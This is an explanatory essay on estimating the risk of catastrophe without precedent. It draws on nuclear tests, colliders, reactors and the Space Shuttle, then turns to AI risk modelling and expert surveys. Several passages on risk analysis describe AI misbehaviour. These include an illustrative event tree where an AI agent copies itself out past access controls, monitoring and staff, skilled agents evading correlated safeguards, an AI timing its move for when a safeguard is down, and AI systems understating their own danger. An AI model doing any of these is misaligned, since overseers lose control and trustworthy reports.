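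Without relevant trials, people have to rely on arguments, and an expert who gives a very low risk may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Even a careful report can supply only that figure, since it can't fully allow for its own mistakes. Readers want P(X), which also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how dangerous things would be if it were.

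Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

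The chance that a paper contains a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. Journals retract some papers for misconduct rather than error, but they also fail to retract many flawed ones.

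An argument can fail in its theory, model or calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 after one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. These people were highly competent, and in at least the last two cases they knew that a mistake would have serious consequences.

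Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, but when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. They argue that their method wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to destroy it, so the two imaginary dangers balance out. Even if their own argument could be mistaken, and there were a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's figure, the remaining 10% would raise the risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

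The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A bridge may stand even if there is a mistake in its calculations. If the reader had put this chance at one in a million, the total would have been only about two in a billion. The earlier total of one in a million therefore depends on a guess that few people could defend. The formula is more useful for exposing false confidence than for producing a reliable number.

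Independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two safety arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both assume that an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, both could fail if that assumption is wrong. Ord and colleagues developed their method with particle colliders in mind. Physicists could base several arguments about colliders on well-tested theories, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

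The formula makes extreme estimates on both sides of the AI debate less extreme. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence is impossible, so the risk is zero. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, the risk is 0.5%, or one in 200. Now suppose someone else argues that extinction is 99% certain. If there is a 30% chance that this argument is wrong, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, the risk falls to about 71%. Neither person can justify near-certainty without showing that their argument is almost certainly sound.

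All of these inputs are judgements. *Big bang, low bar* argues that this is common in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative assessments. People who face an unavoidable choice have to use such figures anyway, because doing nothing is also a choice.

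## How other fields judged dangers without precedent

Scientists and engineers have had to decide whether to test the first atomic bomb, switch on a new particle collider, license nuclear power stations and launch the Space Shuttle, each time with little or no record of the disaster they feared.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Before the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, some physicists building the bomb worried that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. That fusion would release more heat, which could fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere burned.

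In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. They wrote it a year after the first atomic test, so it may not match the reasoning physicists relied on beforehand. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that every collision close enough for two nuclei to touch caused a reaction. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

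At roughly 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only about 1.6 times gains. The assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. Had they been realistic, that margin would have been worrying, because scientists later underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion by a factor of two to four. But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also explains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called for further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at another American weapons laboratory did more detailed calculations and ruled out a runaway reaction in either the air or the oceans.

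Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report that would yield such a figure. Hans Bethe, who was central to the original work, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists had argued that the reaction couldn't spread if their physics was right, but a probability of catastrophe would also have to include the chance that their physics was wrong, as in the formula for flawed arguments.

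### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a kind of particle that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

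*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who said this danger depended on four conditions. Strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Glashow and Wilson thought it unlikely that strangelets would form stable lumps and exceedingly unlikely that the collider could make them, but they gave no probability for either.

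Two groups of reviewers used evidence from cosmic rays to set limits on the risk. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei moving at enormous speed, and they have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Strangelets made in space should also have destroyed stars, in explosions that astronomers would have seen. From the Moon's survival, one group calculated upper limits on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. These ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. The other group's main limit, based on the stars, was two in 100 million.

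Kent objected that these limits were not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone equals an expected 120 deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance equals 60,000. These are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk could be zero. But he argued that the public shouldn't have to accept an experiment on the basis of a limit that allows 120 expected deaths. From the standards governments already apply to radiation, he concluded that the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even if future generations are ignored. The reviewers' best limit, spread over ten years, was about 2 million times too high.

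The reviewers had also misread their own results. One group wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk limit of two in 100 million per decade adds up to 100% over that time. The other group wrote that limits as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. The group then relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist, which Kent accepted that physicists generally find convincing. By then, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version of the group's review.

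The comparison with cosmic rays isn't exact either. Two beams in a collider meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving very fast and might break up before it slowed down. The reviewers therefore had to make assumptions about how well strangelets survive collisions. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error in such an argument alarmingly high when the whole planet is at risk, and recommends that a second team look for flaws in the argument.

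The collider started running in 2000 and has not destroyed the Earth. That outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in 10,000, so we can't use it to judge whether the reviewers' limits were accurate.

### Reactors and the failure of parts

Nuclear engineers were in a better position, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. No commercial nuclear power station had yet had a major accident, so the team calculated how smaller failures could combine to cause one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

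A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's cooling pumps lose power only if the grid fails and both backup generators fail to start. The analyst joins these causes with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities. If the grid fails once in ten years and each generator fails to start one time in 50, the pumps will lose power about once in 25,000 years. Where any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst joins them with an "or" and roughly adds their probabilities. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works.

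Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core had about a one-in-20,000 chance of melting each year. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 years combined, and five cores have melted in major accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one meltdown for every 4,000 years of operation, five times the estimated rate.

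This comparison is a little unfair to the study, which covered only American designs, because Chernobyl's reactor was very different. The three meltdowns at Fukushima also shared a cause. If we count accidents instead of cores, a true rate of one in 20,000 would produce three or more accidents about 8% of the time. The estimate was probably too low, but being off by a factor of about five or less is impressive for a kind of accident that hadn't yet happened.

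Fukushima also illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that multiplying the failure rates of separate parts leaves out events that disable several parts at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and analysts have to think of them and add them to the calculation. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the power station off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. In the example above, a flood that disabled the grid and both generators once in 1,000 years would raise the risk from one in 25,000 to slightly more than one in 1,000.

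In 1978 a panel of outside reviewers praised the study's method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. Even so, the study was more useful for finding weak points than for its overall risk figure. It had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more likely to melt a core than the huge pipe breaks regulators worried about most. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water.

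### The Shuttle's two risk estimates

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, Richard Feynman reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. They ranged from about one in 100, given by working engineers, to one in 100,000, given by NASA managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

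NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and lost two, or about one in 68. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate of one in 100 and more than 1,000 times the managers' estimate of one in 100,000. The chance of losing at least two missions was 39% if the engineers' estimate was correct, and about one in a million if the managers' was.

One safety official had based his estimate on earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

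He estimated the reliability of the Shuttle's main engines in a similar way. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the risk was one in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers put the engines' risk at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at one in 300. They disagreed despite having data because the managers didn't base their estimates on it.

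They also treated warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as this erosion, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. After one of these seals failed on *Challenger*, Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. Insulating foam had also hit shuttles on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

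### What AI does not supply

The bomb physicists could rely on laws that they had good reason to think would hold at temperatures nobody had produced. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes today's systems as "grown", because training leaves developers without a complete blueprint of how a system works. Physics limits how much computing a superintelligence could do with a given amount of electricity, but not what it would try to achieve.

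The collider reviewers could use cosmic rays as a natural experiment at least as extreme as the planned one, because some have far more energy than any collider can produce. There is no known place where superintelligences have arisen many times and left a record of what followed. Judging superintelligence by the record of today's weaker AI systems would be like judging a powerful collider by the safety of a weak one.

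The reactor engineers knew how often their parts failed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but can't do the same with a modern AI system. Companies can still test the safeguards around a system, such as monitoring software and limits on access, and count how often each one fails. But a capable AI system, unlike a faulty valve, might look for a moment when a backup safeguard is out of service. The paper compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

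Touzet and colleagues found that five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. Nobody can give such guarantees for today's AI, so the team wants more research on AI systems that can be proved safe. Such proof would remove much of the difficulty, but nobody knows whether it will be possible for a superintelligence.

### Adapting the methods to AI

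Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each path to an accident is and how much harm it would do. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it to AI. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They trace how each of these could lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to check for paths they missed. They estimate probabilities in bands, each typically covering a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. This is sensible when the evidence is thin, but the bands still depend on the assessors' judgement.

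Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from particular scenarios. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that every step succeeds and by the damage if they all do. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how much AI adds. So far they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, where there is some data. They also intend it for loss of control, but not for harms that spread gradually, such as disruption to jobs.

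Where data are missing, they get the probability of each step from experts through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. The group then compares answers and discusses why they differ. Everyone makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results. Answering alone first prevents the most confident speaker from setting everyone's figure, and the discussion can reveal that two people have understood the question differently.

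Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step. A computer then picks a value for every step from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single number. But the spread includes only the uncertainty that experts expressed about the steps in the model, so running the program more times won't reveal a step they all overlooked.

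*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios to move events from the third group into the second, and that a team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each event would be. The two teams would repeat this regularly.

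Carpenter and colleagues take as their model an exercise in American terrorism insurance. The government describes an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind, and insurers estimate what they would lose. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This seems wise, because people who have worked hard on a frightening story may come to think it more likely than it is.

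The method is promising for disasters that are large but limited, such as an attack on a power grid. It is harder to apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive a claim. In the car-bomb exercise, insurers also estimate only what the damage would cost, but the main disagreement about superintelligence is over how likely a disaster is. Vivid detail can mislead underwriters too, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

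### A worked example

The following event tree is an illustration with invented numbers. It starts when an AI agent working inside a company tries to copy itself to an outside computer. Suppose the company has tested each safeguard separately and knows how often each one fails.

| Safeguard | How often it fails when tested alone | Attempts still unstopped, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls block the copying | 10% | 100 |
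| Monitoring software notices the copy | 20% | 20 |
| Staff shut the copy down before it spreads | 25% | 5 |

Five attempts in 1,000, or one in 200, get past all three safeguards. If agents made two attempts a year, the company would expect to lose control of a copy about once a century. The tree also shows that halving the failure rate of any one safeguard would halve the risk, so the company should start with whichever is cheapest to improve.

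As with Carlsmith's premises, though, small errors multiply. If each failure rate were really twice as high, 40 attempts in 1,000 would succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that one agent in ten is very good at evading them, so that they fail 55%, 65% and 70% of the time against that agent and 5%, 15% and 20% of the time against the other nine. Each safeguard's average failure rate is still the one in the table, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem. But about 26 attempts in 1,000 would succeed, five times as many as before, and skilled agents would make nearly all of them. Their skill has the same effect as the flood in the reactor example.

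The tree also ends long before any catastrophe. To extend it to extinction, an analyst would have to add branches for whether the copy gained money and computing power, whether anyone could still stop it and whether it could kill everyone, and no company can test those steps a thousand times. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew fault and event trees for a takeover by superintelligence. Koessler and Schuett (2023) warn in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that such trees may be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe would also depend on interacting economic and political events.

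### Weaknesses that the modellers admit

Jackson and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto helped write it, so much of it criticizes their own methods. The paper covers attacks that AI could make easier and some forms of loss of control.

Some researchers think many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios. Such a model can still help a company choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

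Another weakness is that most models treat their steps as unrelated, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these connections is hard because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten quantities. Some researchers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how each event changes the probability of others. But a yes-or-no event that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination of their outcomes, and experts would have to supply most of them.

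Adding more detail can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is. Most models also cover one attack against one set of defences at a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting and AI keeps improving. Workshop participants doubted that the few people doing this work could update their models fast enough.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can check the results. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Researchers can test some steps, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system and measuring how much better they do. They can also build several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard first, a company has a decent reason to choose it. But the models could still contain the same mistake,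 as two safety arguments can.

Until researchers have better data, most of the numbers have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues note that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give useful estimates. Some researchers have therefore tried using AI models in place of experts, which is much cheaper. In some studies the models' answers have matched those of human experts fairly well, but the experts disagree with one another, so a match doesn't prove that an estimate is right. It is also circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is, especially if a more capable system might have a reason to give a low answer.

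## Expert surveys, forecasts and personal estimates

Risk modellers ask experts about individual steps towards a catastrophe, such as how often a safeguard fails. Other researchers ask experts directly how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or cause a comparable disaster. Typical answers have ranged from 0.1% to 25%, depending on the group surveyed.

### What each study asked

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes it in detail in Hungarian.

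The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run smaller and longer exercises. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by Normal Tech, discusses the results. The institute then set a group concerned about AI against a group of skeptics, whose estimates appear in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a report by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A third exercise, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about much smaller disasters.

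*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The table gives each group's median answer, except in the last row, which gives averages.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no end date | 10% |
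| Persuasion tournament | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| | Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 0.38% |
| Concerned and skeptic groups | Concerned | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 25% |
| | Skeptics | Same | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Experts, May–June 2026 | An AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |
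| | Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Same | 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

Superforecasters thought a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage slightly more likely than the experts did, but their estimate for extinction was about an eighth of the experts'. They seem to expect AI to do serious damage but doubt that the damage would spread far enough to kill everyone. The comparison is rough, because different panels answered the two questions nearly four years apart.

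A "catastrophe" in the Delphi study can be far smaller than an existential one. The definition includes $100 billion of damage, which by Carlsmith's measure is less than one Hurricane Katrina, and a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000. It also includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which is arguably closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and Saeri and colleagues admit that the parts of their definition may not be equally severe. Some experts may also have thought mainly about financial damage, which is easier to estimate.

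The highest figure in the study was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If the 18 risks above 10% were unrelated and each were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The true combined figure is probably lower because the categories overlap, and a single attack with an AI-designed virus could belong to two of them. People can check these forecasts fairly soon because the deadline is short.

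Months of argument did little to narrow the forecasters' disagreement. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and few participants changed their minds even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. The later study of concerned and skeptic groups examined why they disagreed. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave weight to cases where more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones and to theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on the same points, and putting numbers on these disagreements has not made them easier to settle.

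### Forecasts about work

AI Impacts also asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2042. When asked about every occupation becoming fully automatable, they gave an even chance by 2098.

These answers can't both be right, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The phrase "every occupation" may make people think of particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, and of everything that might prevent machines from doing them. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as the experts' view of the jobs warning should quote the other too.

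Both questions concern what machines could do, not how many people will be out of work. In late 2024 the Pew Research Center asked about jobs directly. Among American AI experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. Yet experts expected AI to spread faster than the public did. According to Portfolio, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

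The experts in the Delphi study were gloomier. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, they gave five risks, including "inequality and unemployment", more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. But that category combines two problems, and the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is less than 1% of Americans' annual wages. A rise in joblessness far milder than Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% could exceed it.

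### Personal estimates

People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" to mean a person's own estimate of the probability of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that these people define doom differently. The table shows some of the best-known estimates and the outcomes they describe. The first, third and fourth figures come from Axios, and the second from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

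| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | 10 years after powerful AI is built |
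| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Same |

Amodei's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does, because a future can go really badly without killing everyone. If he thought half of the bad outcomes involved extinction, his estimate for extinction would be 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range. Christiano's two figures show how much the definition matters, because he gave both at the same time. Lists of p(doom) usually include only his 46%. His ten-year period starts when someone builds powerful AI, whereas Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade, so part of their disagreement could be about when powerful AI will be built.

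Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", then called his figure of 10% "not an unreasonable estimate".

People also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a technology optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Experts were baffled that she considered such a high figure optimistic.

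### Who answers and how researchers word the question

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Of those who answered the extinction questions, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all those who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 95%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey can't show where the true share lies between them.

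A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, but so may enthusiasts. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

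The researchers' answers vary widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which fairly describes these answers. A few very high answers also pull the average up to 18.3%.

Researchers' median estimate of the danger rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of them give higher answers. It would therefore be misleading to report that researchers' fear doubled in a year.

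Small changes in wording also affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey that asked about extinction in three ways. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. The median was 5% when the question mentioned only "future AI advances", and 10% when it mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered each version, so the results don't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

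Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking a question framed around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. An open question does produce different answers. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something likelier. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

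Self-selection can affect survey results more than any other factor. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median of 50% before the talk. AI researchers had given 5% on nearly the same question, though more than two years earlier.

The same caution applies to interviews with insiders. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom gave high probabilities of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. The interviews are useful for learning the reasons behind the estimates, but averaging the figures would be a mistake.

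Sources may also agree only because they draw on one another. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes the published surveys. If so, their answers add little evidence to those surveys. People read the surveys too, and a researcher with no firm view may reasonably settle on 10% because that is what her colleagues said.

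### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction, which can't be checked yet, and experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. The expected date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

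If the earlier forecasts had been unbiased, new evidence should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the direction alone is weak evidence of bias. The size of the change is stronger evidence, because the date came forward by 12 years between two surveys 14 months apart, shortly after ChatGPT came out.

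Superforecasters have made the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The tournament's experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025.

Superforecasters have not necessarily underestimated the risk of extinction as badly. Suppose one of them puts the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 40% and the chance that it then kills everyone at 1%, which gives a risk of 0.4%. If she learns that superintelligence is certain, her estimate of the risk rises only to 1%. She could be completely wrong about the speed of progress and still have good reasons to think people would keep control. But if she expected control to be easy because progress would be slow, she should revise the 1% as well.

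A good forecasting record wouldn't settle the matter either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. They could look up how often governments fall or ceasefires last, and they soon found out when they were wrong. Someone forecasting extinction by AI has no past cases to look up and no such quick feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest imagining someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record wouldn't persuade anyone to believe her about the aliens.

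### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. They write that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a skeptic only by counting similar cases, calculating from a trusted theory or pointing to her own track record.

No past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second method works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their size increases, so they can estimate how often one large enough to cause a global catastrophe will occur. There is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with hardly any models to support it.

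That leaves the forecaster's record, where their argument is mathematical. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and doesn't happen. A forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said one in a million gets practically none. Now suppose both also forecast an election, and the first gave the winner a 70% chance while the second gave 60%. Their penalties are 0.09 and 0.16. The gap between them on the election is 700 times the gap on the rare event, so the first forecaster looks better even though she overestimated the rare danger by a factor of 10,000.

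Narayanan and Kapoor take this further by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the one who always reports the true probability would score better. Under the logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says an event is impossible if it then happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to overestimate small probabilities.

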